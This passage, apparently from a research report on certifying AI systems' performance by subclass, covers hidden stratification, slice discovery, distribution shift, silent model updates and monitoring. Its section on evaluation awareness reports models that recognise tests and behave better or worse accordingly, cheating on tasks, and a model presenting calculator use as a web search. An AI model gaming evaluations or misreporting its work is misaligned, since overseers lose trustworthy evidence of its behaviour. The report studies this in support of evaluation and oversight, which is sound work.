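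Gibbs and colleagues extend the guarantee to changes in the mix of cases, much as Ye and Li do for multicalibration. The user chooses a set of possible changes, such as more elections in small towns, and the ranges keep their stated coverage under all of them. If the user can't name the changes in advance, the method can allow for a much larger set. It then no longer guarantees 90% coverage for each change, but it estimates the coverage to expect. In one simulated example, the estimates closely matched the actual coverage. An assessor could use such estimates to find the kinds of case where the ranges miss the outcome more often than the stated coverage implies.

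## Finding failing subclasses that nobody has named

Multicalibration can check thousands of overlapping subclasses, but only those that someone can define from recorded features. Suppose a hospital's X-ray classifier correctly classifies 95% of images from a new scanner and 60% of images from an old one, which produces a tenth of the images. If every age group and both sexes have the same share of old-scanner images, the success rate will be 91.5% in each of those groups. An assessor with no record of which scanner produced each image would conclude that the classifier works equally well for everyone.

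Medical researchers usually divide test images by recorded categories such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures that come from the image signal itself, which clinical records do not describe. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors do not always match the information developers have.

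### Hidden stratification

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and pose different risks, so a model can detect most lung cancers and still consistently miss a rare, aggressive kind. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

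Their most worrying example is a model trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The collection's labels cover pneumothorax but not chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat it. A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled the drains in the test images and scored the cases with and without drains separately. They also found gaps between subclasses in two other collections. AUC in the table, as in the face classifier example, is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

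| Task | Overall | Better subclass | Worse subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (AUC) | 0.87 | With a chest drain: 0.94 | Without a drain: 0.77 |
| Bone and joint abnormalities (AUC) | 0.91 | Metal implants: 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| Hip fractures (share detected) | 98% | Moderately displaced: 100% | Subtle: 90% |

In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time on images with a drain and 60% of the time on images without one. The model therefore did best on the patients who needed it least, because doctors had already diagnosed and treated them.

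The other two gaps are less serious. Degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent, and the original labels marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal, so some of the model's apparent errors may be labeling errors. The collection had only 38 subtle hip fractures, so a detection rate near 90% has a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 96%.

To study the causes, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five known kinds of object. They trained a model on the broad class labels alone. Its accuracy on the kinds it classified worst was more than 30 points below that for the whole class. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%.

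In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report that their method found groups of chest X-rays on which a model for detecting enlarged hearts was right less than 60% of the time, compared with about 90% in most groups. The X-rays had 20 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other illnesses, but dividing the images by these attributes did not reveal any group with a success rate that low. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they averaged each image's results over all its recorded attributes, which pulls the figures for those attributes towards the overall rate.

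### Underspecification

Even a good list of weak subclasses may not apply to the next version of a model, because models with equal test scores can behave differently in use. Duede raises this worry, known as underspecification, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data reveal only that difference. Suppose one forecaster assumes β = 0.2 and D = 10, and another β = 0.6 and D = 2. Both predict early growth of about 10% a day, so their records will be identical for weeks. But the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak,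 and the second predicts about 1.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks.

1. Train the same model many times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training.
2. Confirm that all the copies do about equally well on an ordinary test.
3. Give them stress tests, which contain particular kinds of case, such as blurred images.
4. Compare how much the copies' scores vary on the two tests.

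Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Similarly, 100 copies of a language model all correctly identified what a pronoun referred to in 96.0% to 96.5% of test sentences, but they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs.

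The medical results are less clear. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied more than expected on one of four skin types, with a p-value of 0.03. By chance alone, at least one of four such tests would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

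A subclass record applies only to the trained model that was tested. If a developer retrains the model on the same data, its success rate in a subclass may change even if its overall score stays the same, so the assessor has to check the subclasses again.

Disagreement between copies, like disagreement between different models, can also point to weak subclasses. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of images showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings, where their average accuracy was only 26%. A developer could look for what the disputed cases have in common. However, the copies may all share a fault. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If such marks help predict the label in the training data, every copy that scores well is likely to use them.

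### Four ways to search

Researchers use the term "slice" for a subclass found by searching the results. They have four main ways to look for slices where a system fails.

Clustering methods group similar cases and then compare the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on subclasses they already knew about, comparing a high-error cluster with a low-error one for each task.

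| Known subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Bears among carnivores | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Forests among outdoor scenes | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Degenerative joint disease among abnormal X-rays | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The clusters worked well for separating images with drains from those without. They were less useful for bears, since about two thirds of the images in the high-error cluster showed other animals. They did not separate images with and without degenerative joint disease at all.

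This version of clustering needs measurements from inside the model, so an outsider may be unable to use it. Bissoto and colleagues avoided this by describing each image with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, and combining that description with the tested system's prediction. Their method, a simplified form of Domino, forms groups without using outcomes, though an assessor still needs outcomes to calculate success rates. It can also assign a new image to a group before anyone knows the outcome, so a group can serve as a subclass even if nobody can name it.

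To test the method, they added bright vertical lines and hospital tags to chest X-rays, making each mark more common on images with the disease so that the model would learn to rely on both. They treated the lines as a recorded feature and the tags as an unrecorded one. Dividing the images by the lines missed the much larger gap in success rates that the tags had produced. Clustering found groups whose success rates matched those of the hidden groups. It also found at least one group that matched neither the success rates nor the marks. This group could be a real weakness that the researchers had not introduced, or a false discovery.

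A cluster can also have a low success rate because the method grouped cases partly by the model's predictions. In a collection of skin images, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was right only 5% of the time. At that rate, the model must have called at least 684 of the benign lesions malignant. The method gave the model's predictions a lot of weight when forming the groups, so this one may largely be a collection of false alarms. If so, it is still a useful warning about the model's "malignant" predictions, but weak evidence that the model fails on a particular kind of lesion.

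Clustering can also miss failures when the descriptions it uses leave out the difference that causes the errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* explains that networks learn to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to their task, such as how a machine took the image.

Another approach is to tag every case and search for combinations of tags where the system often fails. The cases that share a combination form a slice. In *HiBug2* (2025), a slice might contain all the images tagged both "white" and "sitting". The search needs tags, predictions and outcomes, and it can find only failures that some combination of tags describes. Because slices overlap, a long list of them may reflect only a few faults. In one experiment, fixing the model's errors in one slice also improved its results in slices that shared a tag with it.

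Expert review, the method that revealed the missing drains, requires the original cases and someone who understands them. An expert can notice a feature that nobody thought to record, but may overlook a kind of case that appears only two or three times. Looking only at mistakes can also mislead. For example, finding that 80% of the mistakes come from one hospital doesn't indicate a problem if 80% of all the cases also come from there.

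A language model can do part of the expert's work by proposing descriptions of what the failures have in common. *GH-ESD* (2025) does this for images, ranking cases by how well they match a proposed description. A description gives users a rule they can apply to new cases. But it may be wrong even if the method has picked out the right cases, so *GH-ESD* scores the descriptions separately.

An assessor could search the invented forecaster's 35 misses on economic indicators in this way. She could show a language model the misses alongside some correct forecasts and ask how they differ. If it suggested currency crises, she could have it tag which of all 700 questions involved one. The model should not see which forecasts were wrong while tagging, since it might then put doubtful cases in the group just because the forecaster had missed them.

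### How often the methods find planted failures

No reliable general figure exists for how often these methods find a planted failure. *HiBug2* reports that the field has no standard evaluation and that researchers often build their own datasets and make limited comparisons. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a larger public benchmark of 886 settings, in which the planted slices involve misleading correlations, rare kinds of case or wrong labels. Its own method usually ranked first, ahead of Domino and two others, but a ranking does not show how many failures even the best method missed.

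The usual score, Precision@10, is also a poor measure of false discoveries. It uses the ten cases that a method ranks as most typical of each slice it returns. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines the score using only the best match for each planted slice, which is the returned slice whose ten cases include the most from the planted one. A method that returns the planted slice and 19 meaningless ones therefore scores as well as one that returns only the planted slice.

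Returning more slices can raise the score by luck. If the planted slice contains a tenth of all cases, a set of ten random cases would score 0.1 on average, but the best of 20 such sets would score about 0.3. *GH-ESD* describes a different problem with measuring the share of planted failures that a method finds. A method may split one planted slice into two or merge two into one, so the share depends on the rule for what counts as a match.

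### Testing a discovered slice on fresh cases

A search will usually find some slices that appear to be failing even if the system has no weak subclass. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases of every kind. An assessor labels its past cases with 20 yes/no tags and examines all 190 pairs of tags. Each pair picks out a slice of 20 cases, and she reports any slice with 14 or fewer correct predictions (70% or lower). Each slice has a 1.1% chance of doing that badly by luck, so she should expect to report about two slices.

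Now suppose that one of the 190 slices is weak, with a true success rate of 65%. The search has a 75% chance of reporting it. The assessor then scores fresh cases from each reported slice. If she scores 20 per slice, she again confirms a slice as weak when 14 or fewer are correct. If she scores 40, she confirms it when 31 or fewer are correct.

| Stage | Average number of weak slices | Average number of false discoveries | Share that are weak |
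|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 0.75 | 2.13 | 26% |
| After 20 fresh cases each | 0.57 | 0.02 | 96% |
| After 40 fresh cases each | 0.73 | 0.03 | 96% |

About three quarters of the slices the search finds are false discoveries, but very few of these survive the test on fresh cases. Using 40 fresh cases instead of 20 mainly helps avoid rejecting the weak slice. The assessor could instead apply the Bonferroni correction to the original search, but would then find the weak slice only 24% of the time.

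The reported success rate should come from the fresh cases alone, because a search tends to select slices whose success rates were low by chance. If a slice makes up 2% of cases, the assessor needs about 2,000 new cases to get 40 from that slice, unless they can search for cases with the right tags. Bissoto and colleagues likewise formed their groups on one set of images and measured the success rates on another.

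### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model for predicting sepsis, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63 (random scores would give 0.5), substantially worse than Epic had reported.

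Results varied greatly elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

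Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 patient encounters in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The second version did better at all four health systems, where the first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The table gives the second version's results, with the alert threshold at each site set to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

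| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 20% |

Subclass checks could probably have revealed part of the problem with the first version before hospitals used it. Epic could have scored patients with cancer or several illnesses separately, since hospitals normally record both. It could also have compared its three health systems. But three systems are too few to show how much the results would vary across hundreds of hospitals, even if each system treats many patients.

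Checks on the usual demographic groups might not have been enough. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues divided the second version's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. They suspect that the model predicts sepsis better when it begins before a patient arrives than when it begins in hospital, but they did not score the two separately. An assessor cannot know in advance when a patient's sepsis will begin, but could separate patients who have already spent two days in hospital from new arrivals. Demographic checks are still worthwhile. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) found that another hospital model's performance differed across demographic groups.

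Dividing the patients into subclasses would not have corrected two faults in how the first version was built and tested. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who criticised Epic for defining sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model could score well without warning them of anything new. Both faults could have inflated the results in every subclass.

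The best check would have been for each hospital to run the model silently on its own patients and compare the predictions with a clinical definition of sepsis. This does not have to take long at a large hospital. For the 2026 study, the University of Michigan collected 32,642 encounters in four months, including 1,345 with sepsis.

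## Deciding whether the record covers new cases, and for how long

A hospital that runs a sepsis model silently for four months learns how well that version of the model performed on those patients. The record may not apply to new patients if the patient population has changed, the developer has changed the model, or the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, which is a concern with recent language models. Each problem has a different remedy, so the assessor needs to know which one she is dealing with.

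### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a system's record and the cases people now give it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes three causes in medicine. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people with different patterns of disease may move into a poor district. Or a celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to see a doctor about a rare condition.

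Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, and the system does as well as before on each kind. The assessor can then correct the overall success rate by re-weighting:

new overall rate = Σ w_K r_K,

where r_K is the recorded success rate in subclass K, and w_K is K's share of the new cases. The invented forecaster's 1,000 predictions were 70% about economic indicators, 25% about elections and 5% about armed conflicts. If a new user's questions are 30% economic, 50% about elections and 20% about conflicts, the re-weighted rate is 0.3 × 95% + 0.5 × 88% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78.5%.

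Re-weighting fails if the relation between the features of a case and its outcome has changed. Suppose the forecaster had been relying on opinion polls without anyone knowing, and the polls become much less accurate. Its success rate on elections then falls from 88% to 60%.

| Mix of questions | Re-weighted estimate | True rate if only the mix changed | True rate if the election rate also fell |
|---|---|---|---|
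| Old (70/25/5) | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| New (30/50/20) | 78.5% | 78.5% | 64.5% |

No choice of weights can correct the last column, because the 88% itself is out of date.

Even when re-weighting is valid, it makes the estimate less certain. The 95% interval around 78.5% runs from about 75% to 82%, twice as wide as the interval for the old mix. It is wider because conflicts now make up a fifth of the questions, but only 50 of the 1,000 past predictions were about them.

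An assessor can detect a change in the mix of cases by counting the new cases of each kind, but she needs their outcomes to detect a change in the success rates. Even with those outcomes, a lower success rate within a subclass may come from a change in the mix of cases within it. The forecaster was right about 94% of national elections and 79% of local ones. If the share of local elections rises from 40% to 80%, its success rate on elections falls from 88% to 82%, even though its rate on each kind is unchanged. Re-weighting the rates for the finer subclasses to match the new mix corrects this, for the same reason that multicalibration carries over to a new mix of checked groups.

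The celebrity's diagnosis could cause either kind of change. If the extra patients are younger than the earlier ones, re-weighting by age may be enough. If they have the same recorded symptoms as earlier patients but are less likely to be ill, the old success rates no longer apply.

### When the system changes

Developers often respond to distribution shift by retraining the model on newer data. Hatherley distinguishes occasional updates with little monitoring, occasional updates with constant monitoring, and continuous updates from new data. With any of them, a doctor may enter the same information about two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. If two hospitals update their copies separately, she may also get different diagnoses from them on the same day.

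Hatherley calls the resulting problem update opacity. Even experts cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. Ordinary explanation tools do not help because they cover only the current version. He also doubts that testing the new version is enough, because doctors learn from experience when to rely on a model. He cites a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted what users had learned and sharply reduced the combined accuracy of people and model.

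This is a good objection to relying on habit after an update. It is weaker against relying on a new subclass record, since an assessor can measure a changed success rate without knowing why it changed. But an updated system can have a higher success rate and still get cases wrong that the old version got right. Suppose both versions of the invented forecaster answer the same 100 new questions about local elections, and the old version gets 79 right and the new one 85. The new version may have answered all of those 79 correctly, or it may have missed as many as 15 of them and correctly answered all 21 that the old version missed.

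Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score measures this as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the new version gets 70 of the 79 right, the score is 89%, and users face nine mistakes on cases where they had learned to trust the system. Hatherley notes that developers who aim for a high score usually have to give up some improvement in accuracy, and that the score is hard to calculate where people disagree about the right answer, as with sepsis.

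After an update, the assessor should retest every subclass she has certified, even if the overall score has not changed. Subclasses defined by the system's own output need particular care because an update can change which cases they contain. For example, if the new version outputs confidence above 90% more often, the class "predictions with confidence above 90%" contains different cases. She also has to refit any corrections or ranges based on the old outputs and search again for weak subclasses that nobody has named.

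A hospital can retest an updated image classifier on stored X-rays, provided the developer hasn't trained on them. Past questions are less useful for testing an AI forecaster because the new version may have learned the answers in training, so running both versions on new questions is better. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns systems that choose how to handle each task, recommends first replaying old cases, then running the new policy without acting on its choices, then using it for low-risk tasks, and finally making a randomised comparison if possible. It also recommends setting the acceptance criteria beforehand, including a lower bound on success.

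Frequent updates can make it impossible to collect a large enough record. If users ask the forecaster 20 local-election questions a month, collecting 100 predictions takes five months. If the developer replaces the system every three months, no version will reach 100 predictions unless it keeps running after its replacement comes out.

### Hosted models that change without notice

Most users of large language models reach them through a company's servers and may not know when the company has made an update. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent updates" for changes that affect users without public disclosure. The company may retrain the model or change the standing instructions, the search tools, a safety filter or the rule that decides which model receives a request. For a subclass record, all of these count as changes to the system.

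Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only five document a way to keep using one fixed snapshot, and only two list which snapshot each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe.

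*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much behaviour can vary under one model name. The researchers, from OpenAI, measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved in various ways. In the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes in the standing instructions or in what people asked may explain part of this variation.

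Users can check for some changes themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the most likely first words, or parts of words, of its reply. Because these probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, they compare averages from two dates, then shuffle the requests between the dates many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 multiple-choice questions.

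Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months. They found about 2.2 likely changes per model per year among models hosted by Fireworks and about 0.8 among those hosted by Chutes. If changes happen at a steady rate, a Fireworks model has an 11% chance of going a year without one, and a Chutes model has a 45% chance. Some of these changes may be in software or hardware and have no effect on the success rate. Their test could also miss a change that affects only some requests, such as sending long questions to a cheaper model.

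Only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which connects users to many providers, return these probabilities. For the rest, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes repeating a fixed set of ordinary prompts and testing whether the answers have changed. Neither method measures the success rate, so an assessor who detects a change still has to retest the subclasses.

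### When a system can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. It weakens the evidence from a good test record because a system that behaves well only in tests can do as well in them as one that behaves well everywhere. Suppose a system follows its instructions in 99% of the cases it classifies as tests and 80% of the cases it classifies as real. If it recognises 98.9% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real cases for tests, its success rate is 98.8% in tests and 81% in real use. More test cases would make the 98.8% estimate more precise without revealing the lower rate in real use.

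The 99% and 80% in this example are invented, but the two recognition rates come from Williams and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

That experiment asked the model directly, whereas in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how often a model raised the possibility of a test without being asked. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of the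 training included no alignment tests.

Newer models seem better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mix of test and real transcripts. The models' AUCs for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Which model had written the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, so the models were partly detecting style.

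Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the experiment very tentative.

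Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite effect in six models, which did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if not. These findings may be compatible with the Fable result, because the line in that experiment also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured.

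Whether a system can recognise a test matters more for some kinds of record than for others. A forecaster can't predict an election better just by recognising a test, although it might search harder, find a leaked answer or deliberately do badly. The problem is more serious for behaviour that a system can easily vary, such as whether it admits that it failed to complete a task.

### Real use and evidence from inside the model

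Collecting the record from real use is the most direct solution, because the system then has no difference between tests and real use to detect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why a realistic test can also be acceptable. If a task itself looks like a test, it will look like one in real use too, so the result is still representative. Only signs absent from real use, such as an artificial computer environment, make the test misleading.

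Williams and colleagues describe a way to get close to real use before releasing a model.

1. Take real conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and use these rates as forecasts.
4. After the release, compare the forecasts with the rates in real use.

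GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the earlier model's. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which mattered more than changes in what people asked.

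A record of real use may also fail to cover new cases. OpenAI points out that a model's good behaviour might depend on whether it expects anyone to be monitoring it. If so, a record from monitored conversations would be little help in predicting how the model behaves when the user has asked the company not to keep any data.

Interpretability can help with the narrow question of whether a system's good results depend on its recognising that it is being tested. Researchers can look for a pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising tests, suppress it, and run the tests again. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave when a test gave it the opportunity. If suppressing the pattern had made no difference, the original results would have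 been more convincing.

Such an experiment needs a control, because interfering with a model's internal activity might change its behaviour for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that strengthening the pattern in one open model made it mention tests two to three times as often, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. It also reports that different measures of evaluation awareness barely correlate, so suppressing one pattern may leave other ways of recognising a test intact. An assessor also needs access to the model's internals, which most users of hosted models don't have.

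A model's written reasoning is easier to obtain but less reliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam's replies mention being in a test during safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests that used prompts meant to trick the model into breaking its rules. A low rate is only weakly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the share of cases in which o3 reasoned about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time of its release, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

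### Monitoring with an alarm

Once a system is in use, an assessor can monitor its success rate as outcomes arrive. If she repeats an ordinary 95% test after every outcome, she will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing has changed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem. It raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error so far exceeds the original error rate, and the bound remains valid however often she checks it.

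*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses testing by betting. In a simple version, an imaginary gambler bets that the system no longer meets its standard. If an assessor has certified that the invented forecaster is right about at least 80% of national elections, the gambler bets that its success rate has fallen below 80%.

1. Start with a total of 1.
2. After each outcome, double the total if the forecast was wrong, and multiply it by 0.75 if it was right.
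3. Raise the alarm if the total reaches 20.

If the forecaster is wrong exactly 20% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. If the forecaster is wrong less often, the chance is lower.

| Outcomes so far | Wrong among the latest ten | Total |
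|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 23 |

In this example, the alarm sounds by the thirtieth outcome. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats both the risk of a false alarm and the delay before a correct one as quantities to keep low. If the success rate is 60% from the start, the rule takes about 30 outcomes on average to sound the alarm, but if it is 70%, the rule takes about 500. Smaller bets, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.875, would shorten the average delay at 70% to about 110 outcomes and lengthen it at 60% to about 40.

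A long run of good results also delays the alarm. After 50 outcomes with only three wrong, the total is about 0.00001, and a fall in the success rate to 60% would then take about 140 more outcomes to detect. The assessor can avoid this by starting a new total at fixed intervals, but each interval then carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

When outcomes share a cause, the assessor should place one bet on the whole group and multiply the total by 0.75 + 1.25f, where f is the share of wrong forecasts. For example, when many countries elect members of the European Parliament in the same few days, one surprise could make six forecasts out of ten wrong. Separate bets would multiply the total by 2⁶ × 0.75⁴, which is just over 20 and enough to set off the alarm after a single bad week. With one bet on the group, f is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.5.

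An alarm shows that the success rate has probably fallen below the standard, but not why. The assessor can first check whether the system has a new version or the mix of cases has changed, since neither check requires waiting for more outcomes. Meanwhile, users should stop relying on the certificate.

### Abstaining outside the tested range

Monitoring detects a problem only after some predictions have failed. Abstention, which means declining to rely on the system in certain cases, can prevent some of those failures. If users of the invented forecaster had ignored its predictions on armed conflicts, they would have relied on 950 predictions, of which 885 (93%) were correct. Whether abstention improves the overall results depends on how users handle the excluded cases. If they had turned to someone who was right about half of the 50 conflict questions, the total number of correct answers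 would have risen from 900 to 910.

An assessor should set the limits of the tested range before new cases arrive. If all the forecaster's past questions resolved within 90 days, users should abstain from relying on its forecast for an election two years away. They should also abstain on kinds of question with no past results, such as trade embargoes, and on combinations of features missing from the record. For example, the record may include many elections in small countries and many elections without polls, but no election in a small country without polls. A measure of similarity to past cases can help find such gaps.

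Abstention can't protect users from a change in the relation between features and outcomes, because the new cases look the same as the old ones. It can also keep the tested range from growing, since a system that nobody uses on a kind of case never gets a record there. Recording its predictions on those cases without giving them to users, and scoring them later, would show whether the range could be wider.

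### What a certificate should contain

A user must be able to tell from the certificate, without asking the assessor, whether her case is covered. The following entries are for the invented forecaster's predictions about national elections, of which 141 out of 150 were right.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Named snapshot, with its standing instructions and search tools |
| Subclass definition | Which candidate or party will win a national election, asked at most 90 days before the vote; chosen before scoring |
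| Number of cases | 150 predictions from real use, each for a different election day; 141 correct, none unresolved |
| Lower bound | 89%, from a 95% Wilson interval; the required rate is 80% |
| Dates | Predictions from March 2025 to August 2026; certificate valid from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Exclusions | Referendums, countries at war, elections without a published poll |
| Conditions of expiry | Any change to the version, instructions or tools; an alarm from the monitoring rule; a change in how users identify the subclass; the end date |

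If a company hosts the model, the version entry should record whether anyone outside the company has checked the version. Repeating the single-letter test or a fixed set of prompts while the certificate is in force would at least give some warning if the company changes the model without announcing it.

The end date is a precaution against changes that the other conditions miss, so it should depend on how often such changes happen and how soon monitoring would detect them. At Fireworks' rate of 2.2 likely changes a year, a hosted model has a 58% chance of going three months without one and a 33% chance of going six months. When a model runs on the hospital's own computers, nobody can update it without the hospital's knowledge, so the patients are more likely to change before the model does.

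## What can be checked when outcomes are missing or far off

The certificate for the invented forecaster covers elections at most 90 days away. Suppose a user asks the forecaster whether a certain country will have nuclear weapons in ten years. It has no resolved predictions of that kind, and by the time it had some, its developer would probably have replaced it. One-off events cause a similar problem, because the only outcome arrives when nobody needs the forecast any more. Other judgements never get an outcome that people can check. A court that keeps a suspect in jail doesn't learn whether he would have committed a crime if released. No human player can tell whether a chess program much stronger than any human has evaluated a position correctly.

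In such cases, the assessor has to rely on evidence from other subclasses or on tests that don't need outcomes.

### Consistency checks

In a consistency check, an evaluator asks a system several related questions and tests whether the answers could all be correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe such a check as a pair of conditions, P and Q. Whenever a set of questions satisfies P, the true answers must satisfy Q. If the system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't reveal which. For example, a forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should have given it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

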